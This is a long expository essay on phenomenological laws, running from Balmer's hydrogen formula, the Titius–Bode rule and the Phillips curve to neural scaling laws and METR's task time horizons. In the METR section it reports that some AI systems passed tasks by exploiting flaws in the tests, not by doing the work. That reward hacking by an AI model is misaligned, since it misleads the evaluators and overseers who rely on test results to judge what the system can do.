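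Rudin proposed two rules that would make this comparison routine. The stricter would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The milder rule seems better suited to the recent results, because it doesn't assume which kind of model will be more accurate.

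The European Union's AI Act requires less than either proposal. Providers of high-risk systems, which include some tools for assessing the risk of reoffending, must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output, but they don't have to use an interpretable model. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", *The National Law Review*, July 2026).

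## Spectral lines, planetary distances and inflation: laws found before a mechanism

Courts' risk scores are too new for anyone to know how long they will stay accurate, but some older formulas have been tested for decades or centuries. Scientists call a formula a phenomenological law if it summarises observations without explaining what produces them. The scaling laws that relate a neural network's error to its size are a current example. Three older laws describe the light from hydrogen, the distances of the planets, and the link between unemployment and wages. Each fitted its data before anyone had a well-tested explanation, but only the hydrogen formula has lasted.

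### Balmer's formula for hydrogen

Hot hydrogen gives off visible light at only a few wavelengths, which a prism separates into coloured lines. In 1885 Johann Balmer, who taught mathematics at a girls' school in Basel, found one formula for all four of the lines he knew:

$$\lambda = B\,\frac{n^2}{n^2-4}, \qquad n = 3, 4, 5, 6$$

The constant *B* is about 364.5 nanometres (nm). For *n* = 3 the fraction is 9/5, so the wavelength is 364.5 × 9/5 = 656.1 nm. For *n* = 4 it is 16/12, which gives 486.0 nm. The measured values are 656.3 and 486.1 nm. Balmer used a more precise constant, 364.56 nm, and his largest error was about one part in 40,000.

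He did not know why whole numbers should be related to light. But when he tried *n* = 7, the formula gave a fifth line at 397.0 nm, which he had never heard of. A colleague told him that astronomers had already measured it, along with several ultraviolet lines in the light of white stars, and the formula fitted those too.

In 1888 the Swedish physicist Johannes Rydberg published a more general formula:

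$$\frac{1}{\lambda} = R\left(\frac{1}{n_1^2} - \frac{1}{n_2^2}\right)$$

Balmer's formula is the case $n_1 = 2$, with *R* = 4/*B*. Setting $n_1 = 1$ gives a series of ultraviolet lines that starts at 121.5 nm, and $n_1 = 3$ gives an infrared series that starts at about 1,875 nm. Nobody had yet observed either series. Theodore Lyman found the first ultraviolet line in 1906, and Friedrich Paschen found infrared lines in 1908.

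Niels Bohr supplied a mechanism in 1913. He proposed that the electron in a hydrogen atom can have only certain energies, $-E_1/n^2$ for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When it drops from level $n_2$ to level $n_1$, the atom gives off the difference as light. Light of wavelength λ carries the energy *hc*/λ, where *h* is Planck's constant and *c* is the speed of light, so

$$\frac{hc}{\lambda} = E_1\left(\frac{1}{n_1^2} - \frac{1}{n_2^2}\right)$$

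This is Rydberg's formula with $R = E_1/hc$. Bohr also calculated $R$ from the charge and mass of the electron and Planck's constant, without fitting it to any spectrum. His result was about 6% too low, an error that could be explained by the imprecise values of those constants at the time.

The mechanism also corrected a mistake. Astronomers had attributed to hydrogen a set of lines in starlight that fitted Rydberg's formula only if $n_2$ could take half values such as 2.5. Bohr argued that they came from helium atoms that had lost one electron. In his theory *R* is four times as large for such atoms, and

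$$4R\left(\frac{1}{4^2} - \frac{1}{n^2}\right) = R\left(\frac{1}{2^2} - \frac{1}{(n/2)^2}\right)$$

The two descriptions give the same wavelengths. The British astronomer Alfred Fowler objected that the measured ratio between the constants was not exactly 4. Bohr replied that the nucleus also moves a little, and that helium's heavier nucleus moves less than hydrogen's. He could not have derived this correction from Rydberg's formula. With it, he calculated a ratio of 4.0016, which matched Fowler's measurements.

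Bohr's mechanism was partly wrong. In the 1920s physicists abandoned his picture of electrons circling the nucleus like planets, but they kept the energy levels. The formula is still in use, with small corrections.

### The Titius–Bode rule

The German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode publicised a rule for the planets' distances from the Sun in 1766 and 1772. In units of the Earth's distance, it is

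$$d = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$$

Venus has *n* = 0, the Earth 1, Mars 2, Jupiter 4 and Saturn 5. Mercury fits only if someone drops the second term, and no known planet had *n* = 3. The rule gave the distances of the six known planets to within about 5%. Astronomers then discovered three more bodies:

| Body | Discovered | Distance by the rule | Actual distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uranus | 1781 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
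| Ceres | 1801 | 2.8 | 2.77 |
| Neptune | 1846 | 38.8 | 30.1 |

Uranus and Ceres were real successes for the rule, and Ceres filled the gap between Mars and Jupiter, but these successes were easier to achieve than they look. Far from the Sun, each distance in the rule is about twice the one before, so a planet placed at random on a logarithmic scale would have about a 6% chance of lying within 2% of one of them, as Uranus does. Ceres turned out to be the largest of many asteroids, and others fit worse, such as Vesta at 2.36 astronomical units. The rule's error for Neptune was 29%.

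Statisticians have disagreed about how much the good fits prove. Hayes and Tremaine (1997), in *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws*, describe a 1969 analysis by I. J. Good that put the odds in favour of the rule over chance at between 300 and 700 to 1. Good left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto, and guessed at a penalty to allow for this. Two years later Bradley Efron assumed only that the gaps between planets widen with distance from the Sun, and the odds fell to 8 to 5. Efron remarked that fitting a three-parameter curve to ten points with three exceptions takes a statistician "to the far edge of the known world".

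Hayes and Tremaine objected that Efron's assumption had no basis in physics. They replaced it with the physical constraint that planets can't keep stable orbits if they are too close together. They placed nine planets at random distances, discarded the system if any neighbours were too close, and repeated this until they had 4,096 systems for each of several definitions of "too close". They then fitted a formula of the same form, $a + bc^i$, to every system. The real Solar System fitted clearly better than the average random system when there was no minimum spacing, but no better than the random systems under the stricter minimum spacings.

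The reason is simple. Suppose each planet keeps its neighbours out of a zone that extends a fraction *V* of its own distance on either side. If the planets are as close together as this allows, each is

$$\frac{1+V}{1-V}$$

times as far out as the one before. For *V* = 0.25 the ratio is 1.67. Looser packing makes the pattern less exact but does not remove it.

The Solar System regained its advantage when Hayes and Tremaine allowed every system one empty place and up to three ignored planets. But astronomers had invented those exceptions to make the Solar System fit, so the comparison favours it.

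More recent studies have tested versions of the rule on planets around other stars. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications* (2020) compared real systems with 900 random ones and concluded that the orbits in systems that follow the rule are not random. *Evolution of Mean Orbital Spacing in Planetary and Satellite Systems* (2026) also argues that regular spacing reflects more than chance. But fitting the rule better than random orbits do is weak evidence for a special law, because any requirement of stable spacing would have the same effect. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023), which used 4,000 random systems, acknowledges that the stable ones fit the rule about as well as some real systems do.

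The rough regularity probably reflects something about how planetary systems form and settle. The numbers 0.4, 0.3 and 2 have no accepted physical meaning, and some astronomers consider the original rule a coincidence.

### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the New Zealand economist A. W. Phillips compared unemployment in the United Kingdom with the yearly growth of wages from 1861 to 1957. Wages rose faster when unemployment was low. He grouped the years up to 1913 by their unemployment rate, took six averages and fitted a curve to them:

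$$w = -0.9 + 9.64\,u^{-1.394}$$

Here *w* is wage growth and *u* is unemployment, both in per cent. Wages rise by 2% a year when unemployment is a little under 2.5%, and stay level when it is about 5.5%. Phillips had not used the years from 1948 to 1957 to fit the curve, but they lay close to it once he allowed for a delay of seven months.

In 1960 the American economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for prices in the United States and described it as a menu from which a government could choose stable prices with 5–6% unemployment, or 3% unemployment with prices rising by 4–5% a year. They warned that the curve might shift, but events in the 1960s seemed to fit the curve. Between 1961 and 1969, US unemployment fell from 6.7% to 3.5%, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%.

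Then the trade-off broke down. In 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation about 9%, a combination far from anything on the menu.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted a shift in the late 1960s. They argued that workers and firms care about inflation only in comparison with what they expect. In a simple version of their theory,

$$\pi = \pi^e - a\,(u - u^*)$$

where π is inflation, $\pi^e$ is the inflation that people expect, and *u*\* is the unemployment rate when their expectations are correct. Robert Lucas turned this into a general objection to economic forecasting in 1976:

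1. People make decisions partly by predicting what will happen to prices, taxes and incomes.
2. Sensible predictions depend on the policy the government follows.
3. An equation estimated under one policy therefore reflects decisions that suited that policy.
4. If the government changes its policy, people will change their decisions, and the equation will no longer hold.

Suppose that *a* = 1, *u*\* = 5% and inflation has averaged 2% for decades, so everyone expects 2%. An economist who plots the data will find the line π = 7 − *u*. The government infers from this line that 4% inflation will bring unemployment down to 3%, and raises inflation to 4%. Unemployment falls to 3% for a while. But once people expect 4% inflation, the line becomes π = 9 − *u*, and unemployment returns to 5% with inflation still at 4%.

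A held-out test on the earlier decades would not have revealed the danger, because expected inflation was the same in all of those years. Of the 7 in the equation, 2 came from the government's own policy, so the 7 was not a true constant. In the pneumonia example, hospitals made the predictions wrong by changing the treatment, but here the people whose behaviour the equation describes also respond to the change.

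Lucas's argument is valid, but it does not show how large or how fast the shift will be. If people barely notice a small change in policy, the old equation may still be useful. The history isn't a clean test of the argument, because soaring oil prices in 1973–74 raised inflation and unemployment together. But unemployment had already risen to almost 5% in 1970 while inflation stayed near 6%, as Friedman and Phelps would have expected. Many economists still use a version of the curve that includes expected inflation, so they also have to work out how people form their expectations.

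### What separated the survivor from the others

Nobody in 1885 could have told Balmer's formula from the other two by its mechanism, because it had none. Its fit was already much more impressive:

| | Balmer | Titius–Bode | Phillips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted numbers | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Data to fit | 4 lines | 6 planets | 6 averages |
| Exceptions | none | Mercury, one gap | none |
| Early successes on unused data | fifth line, ultraviolet lines | Uranus, Ceres | 1948–57 |

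Counting only the fitted numbers understates how far all three laws were adjusted to the data, since their inventors also chose the form of the formula after seeing the data. But Balmer had much less room to adjust his. Once he had set *B* to match one line, the formula fixed the positions of the other three, with an error of about 0.0025%. The planetary rule had errors up to 2,000 times as large, even with three fitted numbers and an exception for Mercury.

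Philosophers have long argued about whether a successful prediction is better evidence than an equally good fit to known facts. In the nineteenth century William Whewell thought it was. John Stuart Mill replied that the difference would impress only the uninformed, because the theory agrees with the facts equally well in either case.

An example by the philosopher Patrick Maher supports Whewell's view. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, copies down the results and guesses the next one. Another predicts 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. It makes sense to trust the second person about the last toss, since 99 correct forecasts are good evidence of a reliable method, while anyone can copy results.

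Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober explained the advantage of prediction as protection against overfitting. If everyone can see how much a theorist adjusted a theory to fit the data, it matters much less whether the theory or the data came first. John Worrall similarly argued that the test is whether the theorist used a fact to build the theory, even if other people already knew it. This seems right, and Balmer's fifth line is a good example. The same reasoning explains why a held-out test can work with cases as old as the training data.

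The Titius–Bode rule correctly predicted two distances before they were measured, and still failed. Rydberg's formula had much more varied support, from lines in the visible, ultraviolet and infrared, and hundreds of precise measurements could have refuted it. The Titius–Bode rule could be tested against only a handful of distances, and it got one of them wrong.

The Phillips curve would have failed even if it had been precise and had made successful new predictions, because trade unions and employers, unlike atoms and planets, change their behaviour when someone publishes a formula about them. Even a perfect fit to a century of British wages would have described people who had never lived under a government that tried to exploit the curve.

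The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gave the best-known defence of phenomenological laws in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), arguing that they describe real objects more truthfully than fundamental laws do. Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two bodies, but the total force on them is different if they also carry an electric charge. A fundamental law explains a great deal because it ignores such complications, so physicists have to add corrections and approximations before it matches a particular object. A common reply is that gravity still contributes exactly the force Newton's law gives, even when other forces act.

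The formula for hydrogen's spectral lines outlasted Bohr's orbits, which gives Cartwright some support. The Phillips curve is a harder case for anyone who takes accuracy as a reason to rely on such a law. In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright further argued that regularities appear only where a stable arrangement of parts, which she called a nomological machine, keeps producing them. The planets and the Sun are one such arrangement. On this view, someone using a phenomenological law needs to know what keeps the arrangement stable, even if they can't derive the law from it. For the Phillips curve, the arrangement included people's expectations of their government.

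### A network that predicts orbits

Astronomy also provides the standard example of moving from a phenomenological law to a mechanism. Johannes Kepler found that planets travel in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why with a single law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

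They simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in each sequence. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of that of a baseline that assumed the planets had stopped moving.

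The team then trained the same network a little further on a new task, predicting the force on each planet. For the planets of our own Solar System, they gave it the true force at 1% of the recorded positions. A network that had already worked out Newton's law should need few examples, because the force depends only on the masses and the distance:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The network predicted the forces poorly. In a larger test on thousands of systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions. Each of five samples gave a different formula, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. As a check, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that copies the nearest known cases, and the search then found Newton's law in all five samples.

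The strange formulas are probably not laws that the network uses, because a search that can combine sines, cosines and exponentials will return a formula even if no simple law fits. The larger test was also unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so nobody could work out the force on it from the path alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by supplying two true forces for every test system. Their test on our own Solar System is more convincing, because they had rescaled the forces so that each planet's mass cancelled out, and the predictions were still poor.

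A more general test gave a similar result. The researchers trained the network on 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. It often gave different answers for systems in nearly the same state and similar answers for very different ones. They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a few forces from each of five solar systems, without labelling the numbers as forces. Most predictions were poor, but this was a small test of models from 2025.

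An experiment with the board game Othello suggests what such networks learn instead. The team took a network trained to predict legal moves and trained it further to reconstruct the board. The boards it produced were often wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. The network seems to have learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call the orbit experiment the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers must build the search for mechanisms into training, because researchers can't extract a mechanism that the network never learned. Vafa himself said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics there "seems to be a long way to go".

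In a reply from Stanford, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it did so only roughly. Without accurate distances, it could hardly calculate a force that depends on distance.

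Liu's team instead gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then tried to read physical quantities from its internal activity with a linear formula, and measured success by *R*², which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Past positions the network can use | Match to the force | Match to the shape of the ellipse |
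|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With a long history the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. With only two positions it can't do that. For a short time step Δ*t*, Newton's law gives the next position as approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf r_t - \mathbf r_{t-1} - GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

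The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the sun's pull. A network that sees only two positions must calculate something like that last term to predict accurately, so it is not very surprising that the researchers found it.

This is good evidence that the original network's design contributed to its failure, but it does not show that the new one would pass Vafa's tests. Liu and colleagues used a simpler problem, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. Vafa's team had also warned that finding a quantity inside a network does not prove that the network uses it on new tasks. Liu's team chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. Someone who didn't know the law would probably have chosen the longer history, which gave more accurate forecasts.

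## Trend lines in AI: scaling laws and task horizons

A company can usually afford to train its largest language model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of training text in advance. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of smaller models, help it choose. Forecasters of AI progress rely on another regularity, the steady growth in the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Like Balmer's formula and the Phillips curve, both are phenomenological laws, and researchers have already had to revise them.

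### A formula for loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.1, and one that always gave it a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. On logarithmic scales, the loss fell along a straight line as the networks grew. With enough training data it followed

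$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and $N_c$ is a fitted constant. Doubling a network's size therefore lowered its loss by about 5%. The trend also carried over to other kinds of text. The loss on books and Wikipedia was higher than on the web pages the team had trained on, but by a roughly constant amount, so it fell as the networks grew.

The formula can't hold for ever, as Kaplan's team acknowledged, because it implies that a large enough network would predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor:

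$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

### How to divide a computing budget

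Training a model takes roughly $C = 6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens of training text, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of text as $C^{0.27}$. By their estimate, a company with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that, for the same tenfold increase, both should grow by a factor of about 3.2.

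They tested this advice against Gopher, an existing model from the same laboratory. Their new model, Chinchilla, used the same amount of computing but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The constants they published (*E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) show why they expected it to do better:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---:|---:|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
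| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla did outperform Gopher on a wide range of tests. This is good evidence for the formula, because Chinchilla was more than four times as large as any model used to fit it.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference in Kaplan's advice to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Kaplan's team lowered it on the same long schedule in every run. A model measured partway through such a run does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also very small.

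That explanation was probably wrong about the learning-rate schedule. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected its suspected faults one after another. The faults that mattered were an uncounted final layer, a warm-up period too long for small models, and training settings not adjusted for model size. The way the learning rate fell made little difference.

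*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also attributes most of the gap between the two laws to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary because the results then fell on a cleaner line. These make up about 31% of all parameters in a network with 12 layers and a width of 768, but less than 0.4% in one with 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The counted parameters therefore increase faster than the total as networks grow, which makes the best model size seem to rise more steeply with computing power.

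Hoffmann's fit had faults too. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reports an attempt to reconstruct part of the data and refit the formula. The published constants fitted badly, and their confidence intervals were far too narrow for a few hundred training runs. The refitted formula still supported the advice to increase model size and data in equal proportion, but the losses in the table above are only approximate.

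### Why a power law?

Neither team derived its power laws from a theory of how networks learn, but physicists have since proposed several. One, from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, is geometric. Suppose that text varies in *d* independent ways, so that each passage is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. A network with *N* parameters can divide this space into about *N* cells, each with a width proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. If it fits a straight-line approximation inside each cell, its error is proportional to the width squared. The loss depends on the square of that error, so

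$$\text{extra loss} \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, and Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 would imply about 12. The theory can fit either result unless someone measures the number of dimensions, *d*, independently.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed a different mechanism in 2023. They suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, and that a network learns the most commonly needed ones first. If the *k*-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\alpha)}$, a network that has learned *n* skills still loses

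$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

This is a power law in *n*, and so also in *N* if larger networks learn proportionally more skills. Both theories are plausible, but neither has had a success like Bohr's calculation of the hydrogen constant.

### From loss to ability

If Michaud's theory is right, the average loss can fall smoothly even though a network acquires each skill suddenly. The way a test is scored can also make a gradual improvement look sudden. Suppose a problem needs 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 1% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 12%, and at 99%, 82%.

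A company can predict its next model's loss accurately without knowing what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task performance from loss. After a suitable transformation, the results closely fitted the expected straight line in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

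*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of later work, reports that performance on some tasks falls as models grow, and on others falls before it rises. A more gradual measure of success removes some but not all of this irregularity. The review also describes a more encouraging finding from 2025, that loss corresponds closely to ability across models of different sizes and designs if they are trained on the same data.

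That condition matters for a recent proposal. In November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, had improved over time. It suggested using this figure to pace AI development, as Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196* reported. But companies change their training data between models, and they train models further after the stage that perplexity measures, so the figure could miss a large gain in ability.

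### Measuring tasks in human time

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures ability more directly. It gives AI systems tasks in programming, cybersecurity and machine learning, and rates each task by how long it takes a skilled person. One task, writing software that matches payments across time zones and currencies, took people nearly 24 hours on average, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in the 2025 article *The latest AI scaling graph*.

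For each AI system, METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the task's human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the system's time horizon. β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A system with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people five hours, but it may finish in minutes.

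*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) relates this method to item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Overall, the time humans take to complete METR's tasks is a good guide to how hard those tasks are for AI systems, but the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simple mechanism in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If a system has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task's human time, its success rate is

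$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Its 80% horizon is then about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon is about a seventieth. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take people about 10 minutes. Ord's curve could explain why success rates fall as tasks get longer, but it doesn't explain why *h* grows from one system to the next.

### Doubling every three months or every seven

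In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its revised figures, which METR (2026) published in January, show how much that rate depends on the starting year. The highest horizon in the new table was 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every *T* days, a year of further growth multiplies it by $2^{365/T}$:

| Models included | Doubling time | Horizon after one more year |
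|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

A forecaster who thinks progress sped up in 2024 has reason to use the shortest period. But that period covers the fewest models, so one or two unusual results can change the estimated trend a lot.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and removed or repaired others. For models since 2023, this shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by more than half for one version of GPT-4. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

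In March 2026 METR also corrected its fitting method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut would reduce the 93 hours in the table to 74, a much smaller change than choosing a different period makes.

Other errors may have little effect on the doubling time. If METR had overestimated every human time by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the horizons would double just as fast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, allowed for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest people. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true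 doubling time would differ from the estimate.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR can estimate a system's horizon well only if the system fails a fair number of tasks, and by early 2026 the best systems were solving most of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the human times for the rest were guesses.

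Claude Mythos Preview then reached a task-completion time horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above that level were unreliable.

Cheating also makes horizons hard to estimate, because some systems pass by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the system had cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. So few hard tasks were left that reclassifying some attempts could move the estimate from just over one working day to more than six weeks of full-time work.

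METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. It also included work that requires judgement, and the AI systems did worse on it. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

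### Should anyone extrapolate?

People who relied on the trend have made some good forecasts. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, extended the long-run trend to predict a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Opus 4.6 reached about half of that within weeks, and in March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative. The trend had been a better guide than scepticism about it, although the interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon makes the size of her error uncertain.

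Some people who use the trend expect it to slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecaster's post about the January figures, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because companies had recently begun to spend much more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they can't keep increasing its share of their computing budgets indefinitely.

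Critics doubt that the horizon measures what people think it does. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's human times come from a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks are unrealistic. A computer can score all of the tasks, few penalize mistakes, and none involves working with anyone else. METR had listed these limitations itself. They matter for forecasting because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so the tests may cover the kind of work that is improving fastest.

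In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low bar. That objection is fair for anyone who wants to hand over work unchecked, but a programmer who can quickly test the result may be happy with a system that succeeds half the time. Marcus adds that the graph doesn't show how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them.

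New data from AI companies allow a rough comparison with real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, gives the estimated success rates of coding agents on the company's own research tasks. Suppose that success falls with length along METR's curve, and treat the two groups of tasks as taking about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The published rates then imply these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
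|---|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's trend, although it was much shorter than the horizons in METR's tests. The 80% horizon hardly moved over the same seven months, because the agents improved most on long tasks. The 80% horizons are less certain, since they lie well outside the range of the data, and researchers may have assigned harder work as the agents improved.

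Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at a similar 16 minutes, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and Google's at about 9 minutes. Horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a problem, and a specialist can be up to ten times as fast. The rest suggests that real research is much harder for AI systems than METR's tests are. The success rate of OpenAI's agents also varied by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

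METR has tried measuring AI research in money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a comparison of people and AI systems based on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. AI systems were cheaper than people only for budgets up to a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the system. This measure has no pass mark and no upper limit on difficulty, but it covers only one project, and the $2,500 estimate is very uncertain.

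The lack of a mechanism is a bigger problem for task horizons than for scaling laws. A scaling law relates loss to a network's size and the amount of data it is trained on, which researchers can vary in an experiment. The horizon trend relates ability to the date. More computing, more money and better methods cause the improvement, and the date is only a proxy for them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that computing power quadruples every year and that this alone makes the horizon grow 3.6-fold a year, its average rate from 2019. If computing power began to double each year instead, the horizon would grow only 1.9-fold a year, and its doubling time would lengthen from 6.5 months to 13. A forecast based on dates would then be badly wrong, even though the relationship between computing power and ability had not changed.

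The trend could also speed up if AI systems do more of the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect at the company that makes Claude. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a general index of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

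## Conformal prediction: a guarantee for any black box, and the assumption behind it

A forecast or a risk score usually gives one answer per case, without showing how wrong it might be. Conformal prediction instead gives a range or a list of answers, and guarantees that it will contain the true answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, including a black box, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the new case must be like another draw from the same population as the cases used to check the model.

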